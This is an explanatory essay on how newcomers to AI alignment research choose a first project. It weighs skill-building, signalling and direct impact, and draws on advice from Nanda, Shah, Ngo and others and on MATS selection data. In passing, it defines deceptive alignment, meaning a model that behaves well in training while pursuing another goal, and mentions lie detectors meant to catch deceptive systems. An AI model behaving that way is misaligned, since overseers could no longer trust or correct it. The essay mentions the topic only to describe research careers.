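# Skill-Building and Career Capital as Reasons for Choosing a First Alignment Project

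## What can a first project achieve besides reducing risk?

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and not cause catastrophe. It is part of the wider field of safety research, which also covers problems like deliberate misuse of AI. Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing models, some study a model's internals to learn why it behaves as it does (interpretability), and others do mathematical or conceptual work on systems that nobody has built yet.

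People entering the field often have a quantitative degree or some years of programming experience. Their first project is often a replication, in which they rebuild a published experiment from the paper's description and check whether they get the same numbers. *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this over trying to invent something new, because independent research is daunting at the start. A slightly more ambitious project extends a paper, for example by running its method on a different model. Other newcomers do a short study under a mentor, perhaps in a fellowship, a funded programme of some months that pairs them with experienced researchers. The MATS fellowship's autumn 2026 programme ran from 28 September to 4 December and asked mentors to spend at least an hour a week with each fellow. According to *Applying to MATS*,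 fellow and mentor usually agree on the project's scope in the early weeks, and the fellow then writes a proposal or research plan and later presents a poster at a symposium.

A project's direct impact is the risk reduction that its results bring about, apart from any effect on the person who did it. To claim direct impact, a researcher needs a theory of impact (many writers say "theory of change"), which is a stated chain of steps by which the work would reduce risk. For example, a method for detecting lies in language models might reduce risk if it picks up false statements in today's models and keeps working in more capable ones, and if AI companies then run it on the models they deploy, act on the alarms, and catch a deceptive system before it does serious damage. If one step fails, most of the direct impact is lost. Researchers also disagree about which chains are plausible. *AI safety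 technical research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, warns newcomers that whatever they choose, they can probably find somebody in the field who thinks it useless.

### Career capital

A beginner's results seldom do much to reduce risk, so the case for a first project rests mostly on what the beginner gains from it. These gains are usually called career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, connections and reputation that let a person contribute more later.

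The term "career capital" reached the field mainly through 80,000 Hours, which has not always defined it the same way. Wiblin, Harris and Todd (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours*, describe it as anything that will help a person do more good over the long run, such as their abilities, contacts and qualifications. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) lists five components: skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and runway, which means savings. *Should young EAs really focus on career capital?* (an EA is an effective altruist, someone who tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money) defines it more loosely still, as any resource a person can use in pursuit of a career goal. The same post points out that skills, contacts, credentials and money are different kinds of capital. This makes them hard to add up, since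 there is no common unit for comparing, say, a good reference with a month's savings.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, did not have the concept of career capital when he chose between running the nonprofit and taking a job in investment. He says in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues that the concept might have pushed him into finance, and he now thinks the nonprofit gave him more career capital than finance would have. He repeats the story in *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' current career guide, to support the advice to consider doing something useful right away and learning from that.

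*Career capital*, an article that 80,000 Hours stopped updating in 2023, distinguishes transferable capital from specialist capital. Transferable capital, such as management skill or achievements that almost anyone would find impressive, is useful in many jobs. Specialist capital, such as knowledge of one global problem and contacts among the people working on it, is useful in fewer jobs, but they are often the ones that lead to the most valuable work. It also loses value if the situation changes or the person turns out to want something else. In alignment, transferable capital includes fluency in PyTorch (a common software library for building neural networks), while specialist capital includes knowing which published lie-detection results hold up and being on good terms with the few people who produced them.

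The 2017 version of the career guide leaned towards transferable career capital and presented consulting as a way to get it. Some engaged readers then set out to work in consulting, software engineering and tech entrepreneurship. At the end of that year, 80,000 Hours acknowledged, in an entry now on its *Our mistakes* page, that it had put too much emphasis on flexibility and too little on the career capital that the most pressing problems require. A year later it added that the old article was still online and still misrepresenting its views. The rewritten guide came out in 2023, and 80,000 Hours' *What you should know about our updated career guide* (2023) gives the new rule as "get good at something useful", with concrete backup plans serving the purpose that general transferability used to serve. The current chapter, *Career capital* (Todd, 2026), still addresses the worry about wasted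 effort, and its abstract promises to show readers how to invest in themselves "without wasting years".

### Five returns on a project

A first project can be valuable in five ways. It produces results, which may reduce risk. It builds its author's skill and understanding, and this benefit is its learning value. It provides a signal, meaning evidence of ability or commitment that mentors, employers and funders can inspect. It can bring connections, such as a mentor who will answer emails next year. It also helps its author judge their fit for the work, meaning whether they are any good at it and can stand doing it every day.

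Skill and signal are separate benefits, though they are easy to confuse. Someone can learn a great deal from a month on an experiment that never works and have nothing to show for it, or get their name on a paper by making the plots while learning little. A first project can also show whether the work suits someone, and that information can be most valuable when the answer is no. A person who finds out in two weeks that they hate debugging has built little career capital, but may have saved themselves several years.

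Every definition of career capital includes skill, signal and connections. Character and runway, the other two items on the 2024 list, hardly affect the choice of a first project, except that an unpaid project uses up savings.

*MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a public listing for the fellowship's twelve-week summer programme, also separates these reasons. Its "Routes to impact" field has four entries: skill-building and career capital, testing one's fit for a career path, direct high impact on an important cause, and learning about important cause areas. The listing is poor evidence of how MATS itself ranks the four, because the headings look like standard ones from the opportunities board that hosts it, and a notice on the page states that AI generated the text. It does show that applicants can want to join the same programme for quite different reasons.

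### An invented example: a two-week replication

Suppose a newcomer with decent programming skills sets aside two weeks, about 80 hours, to replicate a probing result. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. If the probe can predict a property of the input from the activations alone, then the activations carry information about that property. The paper in this example reports that a probe can tell true statements from false ones with 90% accuracy in a large model. The newcomer tries to reproduce this on a small open model that fits on one graphics card.

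They collect 2,000 short factual statements, half of them false, run each through the model and save the activations at every layer. They train a simple linear classifier on 1,600 of the statements and test it on the other 400. It scores 97%, which is suspicious because a small model should not beat a large one. After a day and a half, they find that many statements appear in two nearly identical wordings, one in the training set and one in the test set. When they fix this, accuracy drops to 83%. As a control, they shuffle the true and false labels and train again, and accuracy falls to about 50%, as expected. Finally, they train on statements about cities and test on statements about chemistry, and accuracy is only 61%.

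The results are worth little. They add one more small model to the list of those in which such probes sort of work. The drop to 61% is the interesting part, since a lie detector that fails when the subject changes would make an early step in the chain fail. But specialists may well know about it already, and one small model is weak evidence about large ones. The direct impact is probably close to zero, with a slim chance of more if the paper missed the problem.

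The newcomer has learned some fairly specific skills. They can now extract activations, split data properly, run a control and distrust a number that looks too good. They have had much less practice in research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing before seeing the results, because somebody else picked the question.

The project signals nothing to others unless the newcomer publishes it at the end. 80,000 Hours advises people who replicate papers to put the code on GitHub or write a blog post about it, so that they can prove they did the work. Here the write-up should include the 97% and explain how it went away, since that is better evidence of the newcomer's care than the final figure.

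A newcomer who works alone for two weeks makes no professional connections by default. They could email the paper's authors about the chemistry result, which is a better reason to write than most. For replications that take more than about 100 hours, 80,000 Hours suggests asking for feedback on the choice of paper before starting, even from a lab where the newcomer would like to work.

A two-week replication is a quick way for a newcomer to test their fit for the work. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Todd advises starting with the tests that take the least effort, such as conversations, and moving on to trial work only later. Two weeks of replication would fall somewhere in the middle. If the newcomer loved the day and a half of bug-hunting, that is a good sign, but boredom is weaker evidence of a poor fit than it feels, because enjoyment can follow expertise and they don't have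 any yet. The project also barely tests whether they would be good at choosing problems.

### The dispute over weights

Most people who argue about first projects would agree that all five returns exist. They disagree about how much each should count, and for whom.

One reason the weights should shift over a career is that career capital gained early can be used for longer. *Career capital*, a wiki entry last edited in 2022, describes its value as roughly proportional to the length of career remaining. Suppose the replication, which takes two weeks, makes each later year of its author's work worth 1% more (a made-up figure). With thirty years left, the gain is 0.3 of a year's work, or nearly sixteen weeks. With three years left, it is about a week and a half, less than the project took. The result also depends on how much later work counts. If each year's work is worth a fifth less than the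 previous year's, the thirty-year gain shrinks to about two and a half weeks, only slightly more than the project took.

People have disagreed about that discount for years. In its 2017 entry on career capital, 80,000 Hours observed that discount rates on talent were quite high in some of its priority areas and seemed to have risen, which made career capital less valuable. It concluded that most people aiming at those areas should enter them directly or perhaps go to graduate school. *The career and the community*, a 2019 essay by someone working in AI safety, argues instead that work in the first few years is generally worth much less than later work, plausibly by more than a factor of ten in many cases, and that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer. If those estimates are right, the results of a first project should get almost no weight. However,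 the essay calls the second estimate "very uninformed" and warns about people who keep building career capital and never use it.

Some evidence suggests that people become more productive with age. 80,000 Hours cites a large study of American workers in which average earnings rose by about 127% between the ages of 25 and 55. It also cites a review of research on achievement, which found that output peaks around the early thirties in pure mathematics and theoretical physics but in the late forties or fifties in history and philosophy. Earnings are a rough proxy for impact, and alignment includes work that resembles both the early-peaking and the late-peaking fields. The figures support giving career capital more weight early on, but they don't show how much more, and they certainly don't justify a factor of ten.

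The choice gets harder later in a career because a job with immediate impact may be available. 80,000 Hours considers someone who could work as an AI safety engineer now but is thinking of doing a PhD. They would give up the impact of the early years and delay the rest, with some risk of losing interest in having an impact along the way. They would also learn a good deal as an engineer, so the PhD should be credited only with what it would teach them beyond that. The same comparison applies to a first project on a smaller scale. The probing replication teaches data handling, but so would nearly any other experiment, including one whose results somebody needed.

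Both the returns and their weights depend on who does the project. An engineer with ten years in machine learning would gain almost no skill or signal from the same replication, because they could already do all of it and any employer would assume so. They would still get two weeks' evidence on whether they like this kind of question, plus whatever the chemistry result is worth.

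## Why do experienced researchers tell newcomers to put learning first?

Experienced alignment researchers tend to advise newcomers to choose a first project for what it will teach them, and to consider later how much it reduces risk.

1. A beginner's results are rarely worth much, so giving them up costs little.
2. People learn to do research mostly by doing it.
3. The ability to choose important problems comes last, because researchers wait longest to find out whether they chose well.
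4. A beginner should therefore prefer projects with fast feedback to projects with important results.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors MATS fellows, gives a detailed version of this argument in his September 2025 guide. He wrote it for people who want to learn interpretability, many of them without a supervisor, and warns that it is deliberately opinionated.

### Feedback loops

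Nanda sorts research skills by the length of their feedback loop, which is the time between making a decision and learning whether it was a good one. He advises people to learn the skills in that order.

| Feedback takes | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
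| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a project; spotting a bad idea without trying it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

People can get feedback on some skills much faster than on others. A full-time month is about 200 working hours, so someone who finds out within an hour whether their code works could correct themselves up to 200 times in a month, while someone who needs four months to find out whether they picked a good project gets three corrections a year.

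Learning the fast skills first also helps newcomers get more out of the slow feedback, because they can run experiments reliably by the time it arrives. A beginner learns little about an idea from a project that fails, because the idea may have been bad or they may have botched a good one. The newcomer in the probing example had a flaw in their data that pushed accuracy up to 97%. If they had missed it, they might have spent three months building a lie detector on top of the result, watched it fail, and blamed the idea.

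Some projects seem to require a skill that is slow to learn, choosing a problem, at the very start. Nanda advises newcomers to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking a problem from a mentor.

### From basics to sprints

Nanda allows at most a month of full-time work for the basics. The learner brushes up on linear algebra, writes a small language model from scratch, works through parts of ARENA, a set of coding tutorials, and practises a handful of standard techniques until they can code them on a small model. In one exercise, they collect 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then subtract the model's average activations on the sad prompts from its average on the happy ones. Adding the difference to the model's activations as it writes should make the text happier.

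Nanda doesn't expect anyone to feel finished after a month. They should move on anyway and fill gaps as a project exposes them. He often sees people with academic habits spend months reading papers before they write any code, so he has learners skim most papers and read at least one properly. (Andrew Critch, whose advice tells early researchers to "consume" more than they "produce", puts the balance elsewhere.)

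The next step is two to four weeks of mini-projects, throwaway pieces of research that last one to five days each. Nanda divides research into finding an idea, exploring, testing hypotheses and writing up. Mini-projects are for practising exploration and testing. A newcomer doesn't need a plan while exploring, but they need to be learning something. If they have learned nothing in two hours, they should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can pick another problem. Before testing a hypothesis, they should spend five minutes listing ways it could be false. Nanda also warns them against switching so often that they never learn how to get unstuck.

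Each mini-project ends with a post-mortem of at least an hour, in which the newcomer reviews what they tried, what worked, what mistakes they made and what they would do differently. At about three days each, they would complete three to six projects.

One of Nanda's suggested starter projects is very close to the replication in the previous section. The newcomer redoes some published truth probes on a newer model, sees how well they generalise, and tries to break them. But the invented version takes two weeks, which is too long for a mini-project. On Nanda's schedule, the newcomer would go straight from the corrected 83% to the chemistry test, stop by the end of the first week, and perhaps skip the write-up.

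In the third stage, the newcomer works in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint they do another post-mortem and, by default, switch to a different project unless the current one looks truly promising. If they go two days in a sprint without learning anything new, that is reason to think seriously about stopping. A project becomes long only when its sprints go so well that the newcomer keeps choosing to continue.

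Defaulting to a pivot makes sense if most of a beginner's ideas are bad. Suppose one idea in five is good. Someone who commits to their first idea for six months has a 20% chance of having picked a good one. Someone who spends the first three months on six two-week sprints, each with a new idea, has a 74% chance of trying at least one good idea (1 − 0.8⁶), with three months left to pursue it. But they have to recognise it after two weeks, which is one of the slow skills, so a beginner will probably drop some good ideas and keep some bad ones. The true advantage is therefore smaller than 74% against 20%, but sprints still look better unless the beginner's judgement after two weeks is close to worthless.

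### When novelty starts to matter

Nanda tells people not to worry during the mini-projects about whether their work is new, whether the topic has gone out of fashion or whether they have any research taste. Beginners fixate on finding the best project, but he thinks they won't find it and that the time they spend looking is mostly wasted. When a reader asked how a beginner can tell a new question from one whose answer is obvious to specialists, he replied that this takes taste and that he recommends "just not caring" at the start.

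He reverses the advice about novelty and fads when the sprints begin, because the newcomer may then produce something public, and other researchers will care whether it is new. His example is a run of papers on sparse autoencoders.

A single unit in a language model usually helps represent many unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a mention of a city.

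Many papers then made small improvements to the design of these networks, or picked a task and reported how well sparse autoencoders did on it. Nanda thinks this work was reasonable while it still seemed that the method might transform the field. By September 2025 he had concluded that it would not, and he called the incremental work a fad, including papers he had been involved in. He expected some people to dispute the label.

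Applying an existing sparse autoencoder to a new dataset is a good three-day exercise for a newcomer's second month, since Nanda counts using sparse autoencoders among the essential techniques, but it is a poor basis for a paper in the fifth month unless the newcomer has a better motive than seeing what happens. Nanda still recommends the method as a tool, especially for researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for.

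Newcomers are particularly prone to fads because they learn the field from published papers, and specialists may have moved on by the time newcomers catch up. Nanda often sees them working on older topics for this reason. Working on an older topic does almost no harm in a three-day exercise, but it can ruin a three-month paper.

### How long to put learning first

Nanda would let newcomers ignore a project's importance for only six to eight weeks in total. Other advisers also put learning before impact, but some would do so for much longer.

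In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo, an alignment and governance researcher, also recommends fast feedback, mainly because it helps people find out what they are good at. He thinks the gap between a great and a mediocre fit matters more than most differences between jobs. He tells beginners to take coding courses, then replicate papers, and then try to extend the results by improving the techniques. Beginners need to be able to code, but he says first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start, though people from physics and mathematics often assume they need years of theory first.

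*Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* gives his more detailed tips on replication. He tells people to pick the paper that will teach them the most and to start very simple, since a project that takes too little time is much better than one that gets stuck halfway. People new to machine learning probably shouldn't start with an alignment paper. He suggests image classification on CIFAR, a standard set of small labelled pictures, even though the results won't affect anyone's view of AI risk.

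Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, compares replication to riding with training wheels, because the beginner already knows that the algorithm works and what good performance looks like. For early research under a supervisor, he recommends choosing a topic that interests the supervisor, who will then give more feedback, and not worrying about whether it helps with alignment. He thinks newcomers might do well to work where they will grow the most for the first couple of years, and after that wherever they can do the best alignment research.

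Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thinks people should wait even longer before trusting their own judgement. Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, tells junior researchers that they should generally defer to their advisor when choosing projects and develop more conviction with time. He very rarely sees a first-year student's research intuitions beat a professor's, but sees it more often from the fourth year on. In a later online discussion, he said to defer for about three years. Deferring to an advisor is different from ignoring importance for a few weeks, as Nanda's beginners do, because the student relies on the advisor's judgement, and the advisor may care a great deal about importance.

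The idea of giving beginners easier problems is older than this literature. In a 2009 essay on choosing scientific problems, the systems biologist Uri Alon compares problems by how feasible and how interesting they are. He starts new graduate students on a feasible problem, partly so that an early success builds their confidence, and later moves them towards harder and more interesting ones.

Alon also tells people to choose slowly. New members of his group must wait three months before committing to a problem, which is longer than Nanda allows for the basics and all the mini-projects together. The two pieces of advice are compatible because the projects differ in length. A project in Alon's field can take years, so a bad choice can waste far more time than a few months of thought, while a newcomer who picks a bad mini-project loses three days. It seems sensible to spend time on a choice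 in proportion to the length of the project, which would mean about an hour for a mini-project and rather more than people usually spend before a PhD.

### Are a beginner's results really worth so little?

This claim rests mostly on experience. Toby Shevlane, who wrote *How to succeed as an early-stage researcher* near the end of a PhD on AI governance, estimates that 80–100% of an early researcher's project ideas are bad. Shah agreed in the comments, and thought that more than 95% of students starting an AI PhD at Berkeley have bad ideas in Shevlane's sense, even though the programme is very selective. When another commenter asked about the most talented students, Shah lowered his guess to "still more than half, and probably more than 80%", but said he had much less data on them. He thinks new researchers have bad ideas mainly because they don't know the existing work, misunderstand what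 the field is trying to do, or lack the intuitions that come from running experiments.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected. He thought that about 20% of the students at ESPR, a selective summer programme, already have generally good ideas in high school or their first year of college. He also named two examples of work by young researchers that he counts among the best in alignment, a series of posts by John Wentworth and the paper on mesa-optimizers, which examines how a trained model might itself become an optimiser with a different goal from the one it was trained on. As far as he could tell, none of this came from asking senior people what to work on.

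Shah replied that the mesa-optimizers paper fitted Shevlane's advice fairly well, because its junior authors had talked a great deal with established researchers while writing it. He didn't know Wentworth's history, but granted that the posts would be a good counterexample if Wentworth had been a junior researcher at the time.

Two examples don't show how often newcomers have good ideas, and neither do the percentages, which are guesses by people who met very different groups of students. The examples matter more if the value of research is very unevenly spread, as Ngo believes. If one first project in a hundred is worth more than the other ninety-nine combined, advice that suits ninety-nine people could still do harm overall by delaying the hundredth. The harm depends on how long the delay is. Three years of deference could do far more harm than Nanda's programme, which would delay an exceptional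 newcomer by about two months and probably help them run better experiments afterwards.

There is also evidence that beginners can produce good results when someone helps them choose the problem. Nanda reports that people completely new to interpretability often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months of joining his MATS group. If such papers are valuable, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that beginners' results are rarely worth much, though it is consistent with the narrower claim that their own ideas rarely are.

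Shevlane's own career supports the same advice. Early in his PhD, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, many AI researchers criticised the announcement on Twitter. He spent a day collecting and cataloguing the tweets, which took patience more than insight. Colleagues were more excited than he had expected, so he continued, adding a few regressions and then making GPT-2 a case study in his thesis. He now advises beginners to look for important work that involves drudgery, because they have more time and fewer obligations than senior researchers.

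Following other people's reactions doesn't always work. Shevlane's colleagues were lukewarm about an early version of his paper on structured access to AI systems, and became more enthusiastic only after he had written a draft anyway. He had more experience by then, which he thinks justified somewhat more confidence in his own ideas.

On this evidence, beginners have good reason not to spend weeks judging importance on their own, but that doesn't make an unimportant problem a better choice. If a mentor offers two projects that would teach a beginner equally much and give equally fast feedback, the beginner should take the one whose results somebody needs.

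### Does doing research teach research?

It is hard to doubt that practice builds the fast skills. Nobody learns to debug experiments without debugging some, and the result usually shows whether the fix worked. It is less obvious that practice also produces good taste, since a person can do research for years and keep choosing dull problems.

In June 2022, a graduate student posted a related question on the Effective Altruism Forum, titled *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* People who lead alignment research very often have PhDs, and a common explanation is that the degree develops their taste. The student suspected that this depends on the advisor, and put the chance that a PhD improves taste at about 70% with a good and available advisor and about 20% without that condition. The student also complained that researchers who study science itself don't seem to have tested this, and half-seriously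 proposed an experiment in which people who are undecided about a graduate school offer let chance decide whether they go.

Shah was much more confident, but he was answering the easier question of whether a PhD improves taste *at all*. He put the chance at about 95%, with or without a good advisor, for someone starting a PhD at Berkeley after a first degree or a master's. He suggested that students might also learn from frequent conversations with each other, or by trying many projects quickly and seeing how their choices turn out. He was a bit sceptical that they absorb taste by reading lots of papers.

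Nanda prescribes more or less the same thing, trying many projects quickly, so Shah's reply supports him, but only as another expert opinion. None of these advisers reports having compared newcomers who started with mini-projects with similar newcomers who started with an ambitious problem. Advisers also tend to recommend whatever worked for them. In the discussion of Shevlane's essay, one commenter recalled Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, telling beginners to trust their intuitions, and suspected that Hinton was generalising from his own luck. Kulveit thought that Hinton and Shevlane were both advising their past selves. Advisers who succeeded by starting small may be doing the same.

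### Can judgement of importance wait?

Even if taste develops last, slow feedback is, if anything, a reason to start practising it early. If a decision takes six months to prove right or wrong, someone who waits from January until March to make it finds out in September instead of July.

A short project can also give quick feedback on the wrong thing. In five days, the newcomer with the probes can learn that accuracy falls to 61% when the subject changes, but not whether anyone who builds lie detectors will care. A person could complete thirty mini-projects and get very good at finding questions that can be answered in five days, without ever having to judge whether an answer would matter.

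Nanda partly answers this in his guide, where he encourages people to look for chances to practise research taste throughout, as long as they don't worry about it. Much of this practice takes little time. A newcomer can keep a list of things that puzzle them, or write down why they expect an experiment to be useful and later check whether they were right. Once the sprints begin, Nanda recommends spending an hour writing down at least twenty ideas and, if they can, asking a mentor to rate them. Shevlane likewise suggests listing at least ten ideas and asking a senior researcher to rank the best few. The newcomer then gets a second opinion in days, instead of waiting months to see how one project turns out. It is only an opinion, and it passes on the mentor's blind spots, but the newcomer still gets to practise the judgement that mini-projects leave out.

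The amount of this practice someone needs also depends on the job they want. Rogers-Smith, adapting Shah, distinguishes research leads, who add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, from research contributors, who add value mainly by carrying projects out quickly. A future contributor still needs some research taste but can wait longer to develop it.

The preference for fast feedback also favours some kinds of alignment research over others. Nanda recommends interpretability to people who are learning alone partly because its feedback loops are short. Feedback takes much longer in conceptual work on systems that nobody has built, and Rogers-Smith warns that people can easily get lost in theory that doesn't help. Ngo tells junior researchers not to plan on purely conceptual careers, and to assume such work is useless until they turn it into code or proofs, with a partial exception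 for work on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Yet he also thinks theory addresses such fundamental problems that even a partial success could be a big deal. Few newcomers would try theory if they all chose projects for fast feedback.

Rogers-Smith suggests a time-limited test for people drawn to theory, where progress is slow: spend about 50 hours reading on one topic, then 50 hours trying to say something new about it. He tells them not to be too discouraged if they have little to say, because the main aim is to find out whether they enjoy the work. Other writers give this group separate advice. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, for example, is for readers who want to help solve the central problem of designing an AI that does what humans want, which its author expects to be very hard.

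Kulveit's deeper worry is that training can replace good judgement with worse. He argues that most people can retrain their intuitions a great deal in about three years, which is dangerous when the only experts are in a neighbouring subject. A student who arrives with an unusual and important question may swap it for one that already has supervisors and a literature, and come to see the original as naive. Kulveit's example is quantum physics, where he believes students learned for decades to avoid questions that could have led to quantum computing much sooner.

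Shah dismissed the physics example as a just-so story. He accepted that students sometimes absorb the culture around them and forget the question they came with, but he would still bet against any particular junior researcher's intuition. Where no relevant experts exist, he would consider spending a couple of years on research in another area before returning to the question.

That plan depends on coming back, and Rogers-Smith, who also recommends putting growth first, worries that many people won't. They might build skills for a couple of years and then never switch to the most valuable alignment work they could do, because it is easy to convince yourself that your work is helping. Nanda's version is much less risky in this respect because hardly anyone would lose sight of their original goal within eight weeks.

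## What does a first project signal, and to whom?

A newcomer who finishes a few sprints may be a much better researcher than they were two months earlier, but a mentor reading their application has to infer that from evidence such as a paper, a test score or a reference.

### When a project is informative

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence worked out when such evidence is informative, using education as his example. Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. Spence showed that a degree can reveal ability even if students learn nothing useful from it, as long as getting one is harder for less able people, for example because it takes them more effort or time, or because they are more likely to fail. Stafford points out in *When trusted signals collapse* that biologists use the same theory to explain how some animals' bodies evolved.

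Suppose anyone who wants a fellowship place would do up to ten weeks of unpaid work to get it, and a mentor takes only people who have completed a certain project. What the mentor learns depends on how long strong and weak applicants would each need to complete the project.

| Project | Strong applicants need | Weak applicants need | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful experiment | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | Only the strong |
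| A tedious task | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | Everyone |
| A paper that AI mostly writes | 1 week | 2 weeks | Everyone |

The careful experiment works as a signal because weak applicants would have to spend twelve weeks to gain something worth ten, so they don't bother. The tedious task costs strong applicants twice as much as the experiment and tells the mentor nothing about ability. (It might show commitment, since a person who only half wants the place wouldn't put in eight weeks.)

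A project can also be harder for some people to take on for reasons unrelated to ability. Eight weeks without pay is much harder on someone with rent and children than on a student with a free summer, so a long unpaid project partly signals free time.

### What different projects show

Nanda tells newcomers that public research is their best credential, whether they want a job, a PhD place or an informal mentor, because it is concrete proof that they can do research. He doesn't think it matters whether good enough work came from a prestigious PhD programme or from someone working alone, but some kinds of output are much easier to fake than others.

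A coding test easily meets Spence's condition, at least if the applicant has to work without help, because someone who can't program will make no progress in the time allowed. But it only provides evidence about coding.

A replication is a weaker signal than it looks. The original paper gives the answer in advance and its code is often public, so a weak applicant can download the code, run it and post the same figure. In the probing example, the bug-hunt and the decision to test the probe on chemistry are the parts that are hard to fake.

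Anyone can publish a blog post in an afternoon, so its existence shows almost nothing about its author. A specialist can still learn a lot by reading it, so it is a decent signal to a particular mentor but a poor one to someone sorting two thousand applications. A paper is more useful to readers who can't judge the work themselves, because peer reviewers have already done some of the judging, although Nanda warns that conference decisions are noisy. A name in the middle of a long author list also doesn't show what that person contributed.

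Employers seem to care most about whether they, or a colleague they trust, have worked directly with a candidate, and a solo project can't supply that experience. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that this experience was the dominant hiring signal, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. The interviewees have few senior people to supervise new staff, so they need to avoid hiring mistakes. They put little weight on ordinary academic references ("every professor says their students are brilliant") and much more on referees whose standards they know. Spence's model would explain this, since a well-known researcher who praises a weak candidate will be trusted less the next time they recommend someone.

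Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, gives similar advice in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He considers the most important signals to be ones that are hard to earn: good research, a finished product and a strong reference from an important person. He adds that a place at MATS helps on a CV but often isn't enough if the fellow leaves without a good deliverable.

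Persuading a mentor to work with the newcomer is a more realistic goal for a first project than impressing an employer, which is rarely necessary. The mentor can later vouch for the newcomer. A newcomer with this goal should consider which mentors would read the result and what those mentors need help with.

### What MATS rewards

MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants. It says the strongest applicants have clear commitment to its mission, credible references, and a record of research or competence relevant to their chosen stream (a group of fellows under one or more mentors with a shared research agenda). It suggests publications, blog posts and open-source projects as evidence.

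There is also a much more detailed analysis of MATS selection data, dated 10 May 2026, but its origin calls for some caution. It is unsigned and isn't on MATS's own website. Its technical notes mention an instruction file of the kind used with Anthropic's coding assistant, so AI probably did part of the work. The analyst evidently had access to individual applications and wanted to improve selection for the autumn 2026 programme.

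MATS's public statements are broadly consistent with the analysis. MATS's *Summer 2026* page gives the same figures of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and about 120 offers to 2,200 applicants is a rate of about 5.5%, within the range MATS states. The MATS application page for winter 2027 describes a similar sequence of general application, central assessment and mentor review. The unsigned analysis is the only source for the scores and correlations.

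In the summer 2026 round, a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. A model then scored the rest against rubrics, and roughly the top 600 went on to the mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. For applicants who hoped to run experiments, the composite score was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. The research score was first multiplied by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they had applied to, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

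The composite runs from 0 to 4. An applicant who earns a 3 on everything would get 3.0 if their research is directly relevant, about 2.8 if it is adjacent, and 2.4 if it is distant. These differences are large, because the typical applicant who reached the mentors scored around 2.4 to 2.7. A research score of 4 in a distant field counts as 2.4, which is less than a 3 for directly relevant research.

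According to the analysis section *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, mentors ranked 29% of applicants in the top fifth of composite scores and at most 3% in each of the bottom three fifths. This gap is partly due to the cut-off, since most low-scoring applicants never reached a mentor.

This undercuts a common defence of an off-topic first project, that it will at least look good. At MATS it would lose 40% of its research credit before a mentor saw it. Outsiders can still get in, but they have to be better than the insiders they compete with. A distant applicant with top marks throughout would score 3.2, and MATS says in its winter 2027 call that it welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience who can demonstrate strong reasoning and research potential.

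A project can be relevant to a stream without having a good theory of impact. A replication that nobody needs still gets the full multiplier if it resembles the stream's own work. Someone who cared only about the signal would therefore have good reason to choose a relevant project but no particular reason to choose an important one.

What counts as a strong record also varies between streams. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, another part of the analysis, reports that interpretability streams favoured mathematics and relevant research, while streams on control (how to keep AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm) favoured software engineering and soft skills. Similarly, Kidd says that an applicant for control research who has never heard of deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training while it pursues some other goal) might be in trouble, while an interpretability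 mentor might not mind the gap.

### Which signals predict selection

The analysis mostly uses AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well a score predicts selection. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Among people who had already reached the mentors, the composite had an AUC of 0.68.

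"Successful" here usually means that at least one stream ranked the applicant. Streams ranked 189 people, more than the roughly 120 who got offers. These figures are also a little circular, because the people choosing applicants could often see the scores.

MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks, then scored how closely their order matched a reference order. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1% in the highest, and that the score had an AUC of 0.65. It gives an AUC of only 0.53, barely better than chance, for the number of kinds of safety activity an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes. Signing up for a course takes weak and strong applicants about the same effort, so this is roughly what Spence would expect. The risk-ranking score may reflect real reading now, but anyone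 who learned the reference order could copy it without effort.

References predicted ranking better. In *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. The gap was smaller for academic referees in machine learning, at 11.3% against 7.1%. Applicants with an AI safety referee have usually done some work in the field, and that experience may explain part of their advantage.

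Some streams also tested research taste by asking applicants to assess a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47% of applicants who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. Among the 393 applicants who took the test, most of whom had already passed the first cut, results had almost no correlation (0.03) with the composite, so those with better records did no better. This is encouraging for a newcomer without an impressive CV, though only if they get far enough to take the test.

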